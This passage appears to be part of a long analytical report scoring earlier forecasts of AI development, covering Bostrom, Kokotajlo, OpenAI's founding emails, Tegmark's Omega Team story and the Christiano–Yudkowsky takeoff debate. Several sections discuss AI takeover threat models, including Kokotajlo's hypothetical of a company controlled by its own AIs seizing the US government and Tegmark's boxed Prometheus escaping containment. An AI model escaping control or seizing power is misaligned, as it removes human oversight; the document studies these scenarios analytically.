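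The gaps observed since 2023 are mostly shorter than Bostrom's argument requires. If progress were a hundred times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, a seven-week lead would equal about 13 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace, well below his threshold of 30. A four-month lead would reach the threshold if progress were 90 times as fast, and a seven-month lead if it were about 51 times as fast. By this measure, the United States as a whole is better placed than any one American company.

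A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo found a mistake in it that none of his critics had noticed. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA is short for decisive strategic advantage), he explains that he had confused a lead measured in hoarded ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 ideas that its rival lacks and the rival gains 10 a year, so the lead is three years. If everyone then discovers ideas ten times as fast, a 30-idea lead lasts less than four months, and the leader would need 300 ideas to stay three years ahead.

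Kokotajlo compared competing AI projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the distance between the cars grows but the second stays three seconds behind. If only 10 percent of the leader's new ideas are its own and 90 percent are public, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows slightly, while the time between them shrinks sharply. He now thought that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century.

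Frontier scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6 points a year from 2023 until late 2024, then by 14. If Chinese models had stayed a fixed 5 points behind, their lag would have shrunk from ten months to a little over four, but it didn't clearly shrink. If it held steady at seven months, the gap in capability more than doubled, from 3.5 points to about 8. Whether the lead in time or the lead in capability matters is unsettled. When a commenter suggested that a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than in time, Kokotajlo answered "Maybe" and called his own model "a bit janky".

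Kokotajlo kept part of his original position. He still believed that a shorter lead would be enough when progress was faster, and that leads of four months to three years were reasonably common. He also thought a single company could probably gain a decisive advantage if it was doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano had agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war, but not that a smaller entity such as a company might. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company, probably already controlled by its own AIs, taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than by fighting it.

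### Scoring chapter 5

The close competition between labs contradicts little in the chapter, because Bostrom said little about the years before takeoff. His statement that AI research needs only a personal computer is wrong for frontier models. The lag he considered typical, a few months to a few years, is too long for the closest rivals but fits the Chinese and open-weight followers reasonably well.

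| Question | Bostrom's answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| How many developers? | One after a fast takeoff, several after a slow one | Not yet testable |
| What kind? | Any size of project, with a likely state takeover near the end | Size: no verdict. State takeover: not yet testable |
| How large a lead? | Typically a few months to a few years | Partly borne out |
| Hidden or sold? | Secrecy possible in a moderate takeoff | Not yet testable |
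| Who follows, and how? | Rivals who copy, spy or work independently, until the leader gets too far ahead | Borne out before takeoff |

Bostrom's prediction about states depends on what officials believe, which outsiders can't easily observe. No government has taken over any of the three leading companies. This will be stronger evidence against the prediction if one of the companies builds a superintelligence while still under private control.

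On the fourth question, Christiano expected the leading companies to sell their technology widely, and they do. Kokotajlo described companies that stop selling theirs. None have appeared, but he placed them early in a transition to much faster innovation, and it isn't clear that this transition has begun.

Bostrom's forecast that a takeoff will "likely be explosive" may become testable sooner than the rest, depending on when the takeoff begins. By his definition, it begins when a machine matches an ordinary adult in general intellectual ability. If the best models of 2026 have already done that, the takeoff has lasted longer than the days or weeks of a fast one, and several companies are going through it at the same time. Epoch's tests of the models on its own work suggest they haven't. If the takeoff hasn't begun, a fast one is still possible, and a lead of seven weeks could still decide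 its outcome.

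## The founding of OpenAI, 2015 to 2018: acting on the fear of one leading lab

In December 2015 Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, founded OpenAI with the engineer Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others. The group committed money to it because they thought a single company might win the race to advanced AI, and they wanted someone other than Google to get there first.

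Much of what the founders wrote to one another is public because they later fell out. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection on LessWrong, reproduces emails from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and from the company's own posts. Both sides had reasons to be selective, and OpenAI redacted parts of what it published. But most of the emails date from years before the lawsuit, so they are good evidence of what the founders feared at the time. The court dismissed Musk's claims in May 2026 because he had filed them too late, according to SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026). It didn't rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its original purpose.

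### Google's position

Google bought the London laboratory DeepMind in 2014. DeepMind's stated goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Few other well-funded groups stated that goal. Google had a second AI group, Google Brain. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Musk testified in 2026 that Google at the time had all the money, computers and talent for AI.

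In a July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that Google Brain had about 100,000 graphics processors and Facebook's AI lab had 15,000 to 20,000. OpenAI had 600. In January 2018 the researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, emailed Musk a count of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. Google had submitted 83, while Berkeley, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT had submitted 20 to 30 each. Karpathy called this an imperfect measure because not every company cared about publishing.

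Musk also distrusted the people in charge. He testified that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had said it would be fine if AI wiped out humanity as long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk wanted OpenAI to be an open-source non-profit, the opposite of Google, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*.

### What the founders feared and proposed

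On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that people would almost certainly not stop developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would hire many of the top 50 or so researchers, with a non-profit holding the technology for the world.

Altman gave more detail on 24 June. The project would start with seven to ten people in a spare building in Mountain View, and its mission would be to create the first general AI and use it to empower individuals. A foundation would own the technology. When it wasn't obvious how to use it for the good of the world, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all".

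This plan for spreading power widely therefore started with a single winner under the control of five people. Brockman described a different idea on 21 March 2016, in answers he had drafted for *Wired*. He wrote that "many agents with about the same capabilities" could keep any one bad actor in check. The two ideas are compatible only if the winner gives away what it has built.

The founders expected to be the underdog. On 22 November 2015, Musk said they should announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to what Google and Facebook were spending. *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (OpenAI, 2024) reports that the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. On 11 December, the day of the announcement, Altman had heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone who had agreed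 to join, and proposed raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Musk told the new team that afternoon that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin".

Musk expressed his fear most explicitly in emails from February 2016. On the 19th he guessed that DeepMind's chance of building a general AI would pass 10 percent within two or three years, though perhaps not 50 percent. On the 22nd he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and attributed to it a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". According to The Decoder (2024), Nando de Freitas, a researcher who had reported to DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called most of the emails' claims about the laboratory "absolute rubbish". The emails are evidence of Musk's beliefs about DeepMind but poor evidence of its intentions.

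### The promise of openness

OpenAI announced in December 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and that it would share any patents with the world. Altman wrote in a draft of the announcement's opening, dated 8 December, that AI should "not be concentrated in the hands of the few".

The founders privately saw openness as temporary. On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded an email from a critic, who warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger and pointed to an essay by Scott Alexander. Sutskever replied that the essay was about a hard, or fast, takeoff. If a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one, he wrote, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He thought OpenAI should therefore share less as it got closer to building AI. Everyone should benefit from the finished AI, but it was "totally OK to not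 share the science". In the meantime, sharing was useful for recruitment. Musk agreed, replying "Yup".

### From ideas to hardware

In February 2016 Sutskever still thought AI was out of reach mainly because researchers lacked key ideas. He wrote that those ideas came from top people, and that large computing clusters were useful but less important. Yudkowsky expected a small team to win for a similar reason.

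By the summer of 2017, Sutskever had changed his mind about how much computing power mattered. Previously, a large cluster let a laboratory run many experiments at once but couldn't make a single big experiment much faster, so an academic group could compete with Google. Then several groups worked out how to combine hundreds of processors on one experiment, which made the smallest competitive cluster 10 to 100 times larger. OpenAI learned this from its own work on the video game Dota 2, where every experiment was already using more than a thousand processor cores. On 12 July Sutskever wrote that no amount of cleverness would produce AGI on computers that were too slow. He asked for 5,000 graphics processors as soon as possible and guessed that AGI would ultimately take less than $10 billion in hardware.

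In the same email, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", possibly through exclusive access to chips from the start-up Cerebras. He was seeking a large lead for OpenAI 19 months after its founders had set out to stop one company from getting too far ahead.

A non-profit was unlikely to raise that much money, so the founders discussed forming a company. Musk wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive, according to *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024). Sutskever and Brockman objected on 20 September 2017, writing that OpenAI's goal was to "avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared Musk's fear that Hassabis could create one, but said Musk's terms would let Musk become a dictator too. Musk replied within minutes that he would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying.

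Karpathy made the economic argument for giving up on the non-profit. On 31 January 2018 he told Musk that DeepMind's operating expenses had been about $250 million in 2016, excluding computing costs. He thought OpenAI couldn't raise enough to compete, and that publishing its research might even be helping Google "for free", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale. He suggested attaching OpenAI to Tesla and paying for the research with revenue from self-driving cars. Musk agreed the next day that Tesla was the only path that "could even hope to hold a candle to Google". OpenAI's staff didn't want to work at Tesla, and Musk left the board in February.

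### Microsoft, Anthropic and xAI

In March 2019 OpenAI announced a company controlled by its non-profit, which capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested that July. According to the announcement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI had considered building a product to cover its costs but thought this would change its focus, so it planned to license some of its technology through Microsoft instead. In May 2026 Altman testified that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise the money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). After a restructuring in 2025, the non-profit foundation owned 26 percent of the company and Microsoft 27 percent, according to The Fletcher School.

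In 2021, former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and several of his co-founders had worked on GPT-3. They have mostly explained the split as a disagreement about how to develop powerful models safely, rather than as a response to Google. The fear of a single winner contributed to Anthropic's founding only indirectly, by leading to the creation of OpenAI.

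Musk took longer to start a new laboratory. When he left OpenAI in 2018, he said that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build one inside Tesla. He founded xAI, now part of SpaceX, in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. On 23 October 2022 he had complained to Altman about OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and called it "a bait and switch". His break with OpenAI began when his co-founders feared that he would gain too much power, so the fear of concentrated power contributed to xAI too, along with rivalry and commercial ambition.

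### The promise to stop competing

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It says that a race in the late stages of AGI development might leave no time for safety precautions. OpenAI therefore commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before it does. It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

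In the terms of the 2013 race model, this is a promise of low enmity towards a careful rival. But it can reassure rivals only if they believe it, and OpenAI decides which projects count as value-aligned and how close they are.

There is no public record of OpenAI invoking the clause, and it has continued to compete with Anthropic and Google. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the promise, since people disagree about how near AGI is and which companies are careful. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, and the campaign group Not For Private Gain lists the commitment among those that survived the 2025 restructuring. But Altman (2026) doesn't repeat it in *Our principles*. He says only that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems. Euronews (2026) noted that the new principles don't mention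 stepping aside.

The clause suits a race between two projects better than the field of 2026. If one careful project is clearly ahead, OpenAI can end the race by joining it. If three companies are weeks apart, OpenAI would have to choose which one to help, and the third would still be racing. Helping a rival could also give the combined project the kind of lead that OpenAI's founders wanted to prevent.

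### Did the fear of one winner prevent it?

If the founders' fear of a Google monopoly led them to create the competition that prevented one, their forecast failed because they acted on it.

The record since GPT-4 gives this argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic have together led the Epoch Capabilities Index for far longer than Google has. OpenAI also hired talented people away from Google, the company it feared. Sutskever had come from there, and in February 2016 Brockman was trying to hire Ian Goodfellow, whom he considered the best researcher at Google Brain.

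The rival explanation is that large technology companies would have entered the race anyway, and the founders' own emails contain good evidence for it. Brockman's notes on pay from February 2016 mention a Facebook offer of about $1.25 million a year to one researcher, an $800,000 Facebook salary for another, and Apple offers of $550,000 in cash. These companies were already bidding for people who could build advanced AI when OpenAI was only two months old. By March 2018, four or five large corporations were interested in investing in OpenAI, apparently just for access to its work. If OpenAI hadn't existed, at least some of that money would probably have gone to another laboratory.

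Google also wasn't producing all the important ideas. In January 2018 Brockman listed eight breakthroughs from the previous five years that researchers particularly valued. Three came from Google or DeepMind, three from graduate students, and one each from Facebook and the chipmaker Nvidia. Brockman was arguing that OpenAI had done well, and four of the eight entries note that the researcher had since joined OpenAI or Google. Ideas also moved between laboratories. In July 2017 Sutskever reported that DeepMind had used one of OpenAI's published algorithms to teach simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. Smaller laboratories could copy Google's published work as easily as Google could copy theirs, though Karpathy worried that such copying favoured Google.

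A rough check is to remove OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI from the ranking of 1 September 2026. Moonshot, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta are left at the top, within 2.1 points of one another, or about two months at the current rate of progress. Even then, Google would not have been alone. But the check ignores OpenAI's influence on those five companies, which could study its products, train on its models' outputs and see how much money a chatbot could make. Without OpenAI, they might all have been years behind where they are now, and Google might have kept a longer lead for a while.

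The fear of a single leader therefore explains which companies are at the frontier much better than it explains why there are several. A lasting Google monopoly was unlikely even without OpenAI, because Facebook was spending on AI and other corporations were interested in it. OpenAI's founders probably made the competition start sooner, though nobody can say by how much. They also made their original plan harder to carry out, because each new laboratory was another competitor that would have to slow down.

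### The five questions

The founders didn't agree on everything, and their views changed between 2015 and 2018. These answers best represent the views they acted on.

| Question | The founders' answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| How many developers? | One winner, probably Google, unless someone built a counterweight | Several before AGI, after they acted: no verdict. One winner at AGI: not yet testable |
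| What kind? | A huge technology company, or a non-profit to oppose it | Companies: borne out. Non-profit without a commercial arm: contradicted |
| How large a lead? | Google's was almost impossible to overcome | Contradicted |
| Hidden or sold? | OpenAI would share its research at first, and less of it later | Borne out, but they didn't expect to depend on selling products |
| Who follows, and how? | Rivals who copy published work, and China by any means available | Copying: borne out. Theft: no verdict |

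On 21 July 2017, after Musk had forwarded an article about China's AI plans, Brockman wrote that OpenAI should be a non-profit until the end of the year, a for-profit that also built hardware from 2018, and then a "government project", with question marks for the date. The for-profit stage came a year late and without the hardware business. The government project has not happened, and that prediction can't be scored because Brockman gave no date.

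In his most dismissive forecast, on 26 December 2018, Musk gave OpenAI a 0 percent chance of being relevant next to Google "without a dramatic change in execution and resources", and said it needed billions of dollars a year. OpenAI then got billions, so its later success does not clearly prove that forecast wrong. His earlier claim that only Tesla could compete was unconditional, and it was wrong. Karpathy had seen no way other than Tesla to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade", when he put Google's value at $800 billion. By the trial in 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, though that valuation does not establish that its finances are sustainable.

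The belief that the first company to reach AGI will win outright has persisted despite all these competitors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told the court in 2026 that the first company to get there would have a very big advantage and a growing lead over everyone else, ABC News reported.

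## Tegmark's Omega Team (2017): a secret group inside a company

In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) imagines that the Omega Team, a secret group inside a commercial AI company, is the first to build a superintelligent machine. Over several years, the team uses the machine, called Prometheus, to take control of the world's media, most of its industry and in effect its government. Almost nobody outside the team knows what is behind the takeover. Tegmark opens the book with the story and returns to it in chapter 4 to point out its weaknesses.

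The company earns its money from narrow AI products. Most of its staff think the Omegas are dreamers who are decades from success, and the Omegas encourage that belief. The Omegas go ahead because they believe that if they don't build the machine first, someone less idealistic will. OpenAI's founders had a similar reason in 2015.

### Ten versions in a day

Prometheus starts out well below human level at many things, including social skills. The Omegas have focused on making it good at programming AI systems because they accept Good's argument that a machine able to design better machines will set off an intelligence explosion. They expect Prometheus to teach itself everything else afterwards.

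On the morning of the launch, Prometheus is slightly worse than the team at programming AI systems but vastly faster. It does the equivalent of thousands of person-years of programming in the time it takes them to have a drink. Version 2 is ready within an hour, version 5 after five hours and version 10 by nightfall.

That pace implies an enormous amount of computing. A programmer works about 2,000 hours a year, so a machine that did even 1,000 person-years of work in its first hour would match two million people. In chapter 4 Tegmark explains the speed with Bostrom's idea of a hardware overhang, which means having far more computing power than good software would need. The Omegas' first software is poor, and they make up for it with vast amounts of hardware. Prometheus can therefore improve many times over by rewriting its software, without waiting for new machines. It also has a copy of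 much of the internet to learn from once it is clever enough.

No AI development since 2017 has moved at that speed. At the rate leading models have been replaced since 2024, three companies together take about 15 months to produce nine new versions.

### Earning money in secret

The Omegas' first income comes from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where businesses pay people small sums for chores such as transcribing a recording or describing a web page. Version 10 can do about half the kinds of chores listed there. For each kind, it writes a small program that does only that chore, and the Omegas run these programs on computers rented from Amazon, using thousands of false names. They earn more than $2 for every dollar they spend on rent. Customers pay after about eight hours, so the money doubles three times a day. At that rate, about $15,000 on Friday night would become $1 million by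 Sunday night. The Omegas limit their income to about $1 million a day to avoid attracting attention.

The Omegas choose their next product by asking what could reveal Prometheus or let it escape. The main system has no internet connection. Each transcription program runs inside a simulated computer that takes in one audio file, puts out one text and then erases its memory. The Omegas rule out computer games, which would be very profitable, because the code would have to run on customers' machines, where it might spread or a curious player might take it apart. They rule out selling other software for the same reason.

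The team chooses films and television series, which it considers safe to release, and opens a streaming service. The service earns $10 million a day within a month and more than $100 million a day after three months. When people start to suspect that a powerful AI is involved, the company says it buys its programmes from independent producers in places few journalists will visit, such as Yakutsk. It also hires screenwriters who know nothing about Prometheus.

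The Omegas use this money to build data centres through shell companies. They pass Prometheus's research reports to human engineers, who believe colleagues at other sites wrote them. Within two years these engineers have produced the best computer hardware in the world. In the text Nautilus printed, the Omegas keep this hardware to themselves "to avoid helping outside competition".

### What the plan depends on

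The plan fails if anyone else has a similar machine. Hanson pointed out in his Overcoming Bias review, *Tegmark’s Book of Foom*, that no other team on Earth comes close while the Omegas take over. He thought Tegmark had given little reason to expect such a lead, since teams have usually had only modest leads over one another. He accepted that a team would stay ahead if it found a fast enough way to grow and kept it secret, but said this didn't make finding such a way any more likely.

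Tegmark agreed that the Omegas' quick profits depended on their monopoly. If several companies had software that could do the chores on Mechanical Turk, he wrote, competition would push the price of those chores to almost nothing, and the Omegas' other quick profits would disappear in the same way. The market of 2026 resembles this competitive case. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, a 1,000-word text costs about seven cents, or somewhat more if the model reasons at length first. A business that can buy the text directly has little reason to pay much more for it from an AI posing as a human worker.

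The Omegas also need a much longer lead than the speed of the first weekend suggests. A lead of seven weeks, roughly the gap between one leading model and the next in recent years, would be enough for Prometheus to become superhuman before a rival caught up. But the Omegas fear losing control, so they refuse to give Prometheus robots or internet access and have to wait while people build and test its designs. The new hardware takes up to two years, and the political takeover takes longer. A rival seven weeks behind would arrive about two weeks after the streaming service reached $10 million a day, and could start selling cheap films of its own. Tegmark noted that Prometheus could take over much faster if it escaped, which would leave other people less time to stop it.

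The group also has to keep its secret for years, and Tegmark doubted that it could. He thought that even in 2017 a project of this size would struggle to hide from state surveillance, and that advances in AI might make hiding even harder. In one variation, armed agents raid the headquarters and seize Prometheus. They say they work for the federal government, but they may work for a foreign state or a competitor.

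The leading companies of 2026 don't hide that their best models exist, so rivals can see what is possible, hire researchers who know how it was done, and train their own systems on the models' answers. Selling films instead of access to the model prevents this kind of training, called distillation, because rivals can't query the model.

Rented computers are enough for the chores and for producing the films, but Prometheus itself runs on the company's custom-built cluster, in a vast room full of racks. (Hanson's review describes the machine as learning the chores without vast amounts of hardware, which conflicts with Tegmark's explanation in chapter 4.) Tegmark wrote that there was no longer a strong argument that hardware would be too weak or too expensive for human-level AI. A critic in New Left Review complained that he had "no time for the computer engineer's practical difficulties" in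 building a superintelligence. Money turned out to be one of those difficulties. In the story, the income from chores spares the team some awkward requests to the chief financial officer. A frontier model now costs so much that the chief financial officer would have to know about the project.

Unlike the Omegas, the frontier companies make their money by selling use of the model itself. Customers often use it to write software, which the Omegas considered too dangerous to sell.

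### What came close

Tegmark was right to put the AI in his scenario inside a company. It was already familiar in 2017 for a profitable business to fund long-range research, as Google did by covering DeepMind's losses. All three companies that have led since 2023 fund at least part of their research by selling AI.

He was also right that programming would matter. GPT-5.3 Codex, OpenAI's specialised coding model, held the top score on Epoch's index for a few weeks in early 2026. The leading laboratories now use their own models heavily to write code and help research the next ones. The Omegas set out to start the same feedback loop, but the real one is far slower, and people still direct the work. No laboratory has announced a model that redesigns itself from one version to the next without help.

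Prometheus programs first, then learns to read, write and make films. Language models instead learned to write fluent prose before they were much use as programmers, so companies had something to sell long before the models could contribute to AI research. Hanson objected that Tegmark's machine becomes generally clever first and then needs only modest data for each task, whereas people mostly learn specific skills and transfer them badly. Language models fall somewhere between the two descriptions, since they need huge amounts of text to begin with but can then do many tasks with few or no further examples.

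A group like the Omega Team could exist in 2026 without appearing in any public ranking. It would most likely be inside a company that already sells AI, since few other organisations have enough computers. A company that kept a far better model for its own research would resemble the Omegas' employer quite closely, except that rivals could study its public products, which would probably be weaker models related to the secret one.

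### Slow takeoff and several winners

Tegmark described the fastest and most dramatic scenarios "not because they're necessarily the most likely", but because nobody could show that they were extremely unlikely. He wanted people to understand them well enough to take precautions. He wrote in a footnote that he set the story in the economy of 2017 for simplicity, although most researchers thought human-level AI was at least decades away. At a conference he helped to organise in Puerto Rico, about half of the AI experts guessed that it would arrive by 2055. At a follow-up meeting two years later, that date was 2047.

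Tegmark's fast scenarios share a takeoff lasting days and a single power in control at the end. He noted that well-known researchers disagreed about whether either was likely, and concluded that "we simply don't know yet". Like Bostrom, he thought a takeoff lasting decades would give other companies time to catch up.

The speed of an intelligence explosion depends partly on whether each improvement needs only new software, which can take minutes, or new hardware, which can take months or years. It also depends on cost. Tegmark asks the reader to imagine an AI that costs $1 million for every hour of human-level work. It would make headlines, but the company would keep using human programmers to improve it because they would be far cheaper. Suppose the programmers gradually cut the cost to $100,000 an hour, then $10,000, and eventually $1. The company would replace them with the AI only once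 it cost much less than their wages, and the explosion would begin only then.

This describes the years since 2023 better than the story does, because rivals can catch up while people are still bringing the cost down. It also shows that the story depends on Prometheus already being extremely cheap to run on its first morning, since the work of two million programmers at $1 an hour each would cost $2 million an hour.

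Tegmark then asks whether power tends to concentrate. Cells form bodies, people form companies and countries form alliances when none of them would do better by leaving, and he calls each stable arrangement a Nash equilibrium. The present world of competing countries and companies is one such arrangement. He thought a single world federation would probably also be stable with existing technology, but that people might be unable or unwilling to switch to it. Better transport and communication have generally produced larger units, and he expected superintelligence to continue the trend.

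Physics makes complete central control difficult, though. A message takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return. Tegmark calculated that for a small AI performing an operation every billionth of a second, that delay would feel as long as four months does to a person. Even a machine that ruled the planet would therefore have to leave most decisions to local machines.

In chapter 5, Tegmark describes a future with many superintelligent machines, which own most of the world's computing facilities, compete with one another and respect property rights. People keep their own land and can live apart from the machines. Tegmark doubts this would last, because the machines might merge or the cleverest might take over. He also thinks that if competing groups of people each controlled a superintelligence, whichever group believed it had the stronger one might be tempted to attack first.

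Hanson doubted that many AIs would naturally become one, since related systems haven't usually behaved that way. He added that a slow historical trend towards coordination hardly implied that one AI would quickly take over the world. Several companies have competed since 2023 without one absorbing the rest, but this is weak evidence because none of them has a superintelligence.

### The five questions

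The story can be compared with the field of 2026 as an illustration, but it isn't scored as a forecast because Tegmark didn't say it would happen. The scores in the last column are for claims he made himself, outside the story.

| Question | In the story | As an illustration | Tegmark's own claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many developers? | One, with nobody close | Poor guide | One is likely after a fast takeoff, several after a slow one: not yet testable |
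| What kind? | A secret team inside a company | Right about the company, wrong about the secret team | No general claim: no verdict |
| How large a lead? | Years | Poor guide | None stated: no verdict |
| Hidden or sold? | Hidden, with income from chores and films | Poor guide | Hiding a large project from governments would be hard: no verdict |
| Who follows, and how? | Nobody | Poor guide | Other companies, if takeoff is slow: not yet testable |

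Someone who used the story to plan for the years before takeoff would have looked for a media company that released unusually many good films, but the real developers were advertising their models to the public. The story may still help in thinking about what a company could do with a large secret lead.

After watching Larry Page and Elon Musk argue about AI late into the night at a party in July 2015, Tegmark guessed that if superintelligent digital life spread through the universe in his lifetime, it would be because of Page's decisions. Page's company, Google, has led Epoch's index for less time than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the guess cannot be tested yet because it is conditional on superintelligence.

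## Forecasts of many developers, 2018 to 2021: Christiano, Drexler and Kokotajlo

Tegmark's Omegas had no rivals, but other writers of the same period who also took the dangers of AI seriously expected many competing developers. Christiano argued in 2018 that competition would lead developers to build AI systems at every intermediate level of capability on the way to powerful AI. In 2019 Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, described an economy of AI services with no single mind at its centre. In 2021 Kokotajlo published a year-by-year story with several leading laboratories, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition among many companies could destroy humanity without any of them taking over.

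Like Hanson's economy-wide view, these forecasts show that the expectation of a single leader was never universal. All of them correctly predicted several developers, but some of their reasons have held up much better than others.

### Christiano: a slightly worse system comes first

*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) starts from the claim that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one. That system would still be very useful, so it would already be changing the world.

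The argument depends on investors' incentives. Suppose a company can raise a large sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, somebody could have raised half as much to train an AI that would only transform the world, and earned enormous profits for six months. Investors have the same reason to act at each earlier step, so no project should be able to jump from ordinary technology to world domination. Christiano applied the same reasoning to war. If an AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a rival could have spent less money earlier to gain a smaller military advantage and used it to take the owner's assets.

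He defined a slow takeoff by how fast the world economy grows. World output now doubles roughly every 25 years. In a slow takeoff, it doubles over a complete four-year period, growing about 19 percent a year, before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If each doubling took half as long as the one before, the one-year doubling would start six years after the four-year doubling started. Bostrom would have called this a moderate takeoff, which he thought could have either one winner or several.

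Christiano's definition doesn't specify the number of developers, and his main argument doesn't settle it either. The slightly worse system in that argument might come from the same company as the better one. OpenAI has often replaced its own leading model, and a monopolist could also improve its product in small steps. Small steps imply many developers only if outsiders can see which research is worth doing and can afford to do it.

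Christiano supplied that assumption in September 2021, when he and Yudkowsky discussed the essay's arguments at length online (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He estimated that the world was then spending about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and he expected spending to reach trillions before takeoff. He argued that a project can make a sudden leap if others have barely tried, but that leaps are much harder in an industry that has already spent heavily and found the easy improvements. His example of a leap was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which came from putting a large team on a problem that individual programmers had worked on before.

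This has described the field well since 2023, as margins have been small and the lead has changed hands quickly. Christiano was not certain that takeoff itself would be so gradual, and Alexander reports in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky accepted that every invention has precursors but denied that those precursors must have much effect. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas handled a tenth as many transactions. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's machinery but have not travelled a tenth of the way to the Moon. An AI might likewise have nearly all the necessary parts and be of little use until someone added the last one.

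Christiano replied that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, while AI companies try hard to make their systems useful. If a small change would make a product ten times better, some company should find it early. Yudkowsky thought this reply explained away the best available example without showing that AI would be different.

Yudkowsky's second objection bears more directly on the number of developers. He said that Christiano's world contains no secrets, which the investor Peter Thiel defines as things that can be known but that few people know yet. In that world, everyone can see the path to powerful AI, and everyone with money is already pursuing it. Yudkowsky thought that somebody could instead spend $1 billion on the crucial method before anyone else had spent $100 million. The Wright brothers' aeroplane accounted for a tiny part of the world's spending on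 travelling machines. Even if AI as a whole attracted a trillion dollars, the decisive prototype might be "off to one side" of the investment.

He added that crowded industries can have leaders too. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, held a manufacturing advantage that its rivals had spent billions trying to match, and Intel had held one before it. Christiano answered that far more money would be at stake in AI.

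They discussed Nvidia as a similar case. Christiano thought it was selling its graphics processors at about ten times their cost and that competition would reduce this markup. He also expected Nvidia's shares to do worse than those of other companies that stood to gain from AI. But Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled in a year to $96 billion by July 2026 (Fortune, 2026, *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates*). Revenue doesn't reveal the markup, but this growth is hard to reconcile with Nvidia losing its lead. Frontier model developers have caught up with one another, but few companies have caught up with Nvidia, which those developers depend on heavily. Large investment alone therefore doesn't guarantee close competition.

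Yudkowsky had allowed for something like the present field. He could imagine that the first route to powerful AI would be one that had already made people rich, and would therefore be full of "competing chasers for the gold rush". He considered this possible but unlike most of the history of technology. Such a rush has since happened, but no one can yet say whether the developers are pursuing the method that will eventually matter, and Byrnes still defends that part of the objection.

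### How much AI should earn before takeoff

Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find something to bet on, because Yudkowsky's view allowed almost anything to happen until shortly before the end. Christiano later suggested looking at revenue. On the slow view, general AI systems should be earning tens of trillions of dollars a year by the time they can make the world economy double annually. He thought the fast view implied less, anywhere from $10 million, for a few people in a basement, to $10 trillion.

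That range covers six tenfold steps. If takeoff is equally likely to begin at each step, every step that passes without one counts against the fast view. After *k* steps, the odds shift towards the slow view by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-k/6}$$

Christiano guessed that general AI systems would earn about $1 billion in 2023. That is two tenfold steps up from $10 million, which gives a factor of 1.5. At $100 billion a year, the factor is 3.

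Revenue has reached roughly that level. Reuters (2026) reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* that Anthropic was earning at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July 2026. Estimates for OpenAI vary more. The Business Times put its annual rate at over $40 billion in August, and Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion in late September. Even with the lower OpenAI figure, the two companies' combined annual rate is more than $100 billion. Someone who had given a fast takeoff a one-in-three chance at the start would now give it about 14 percent.

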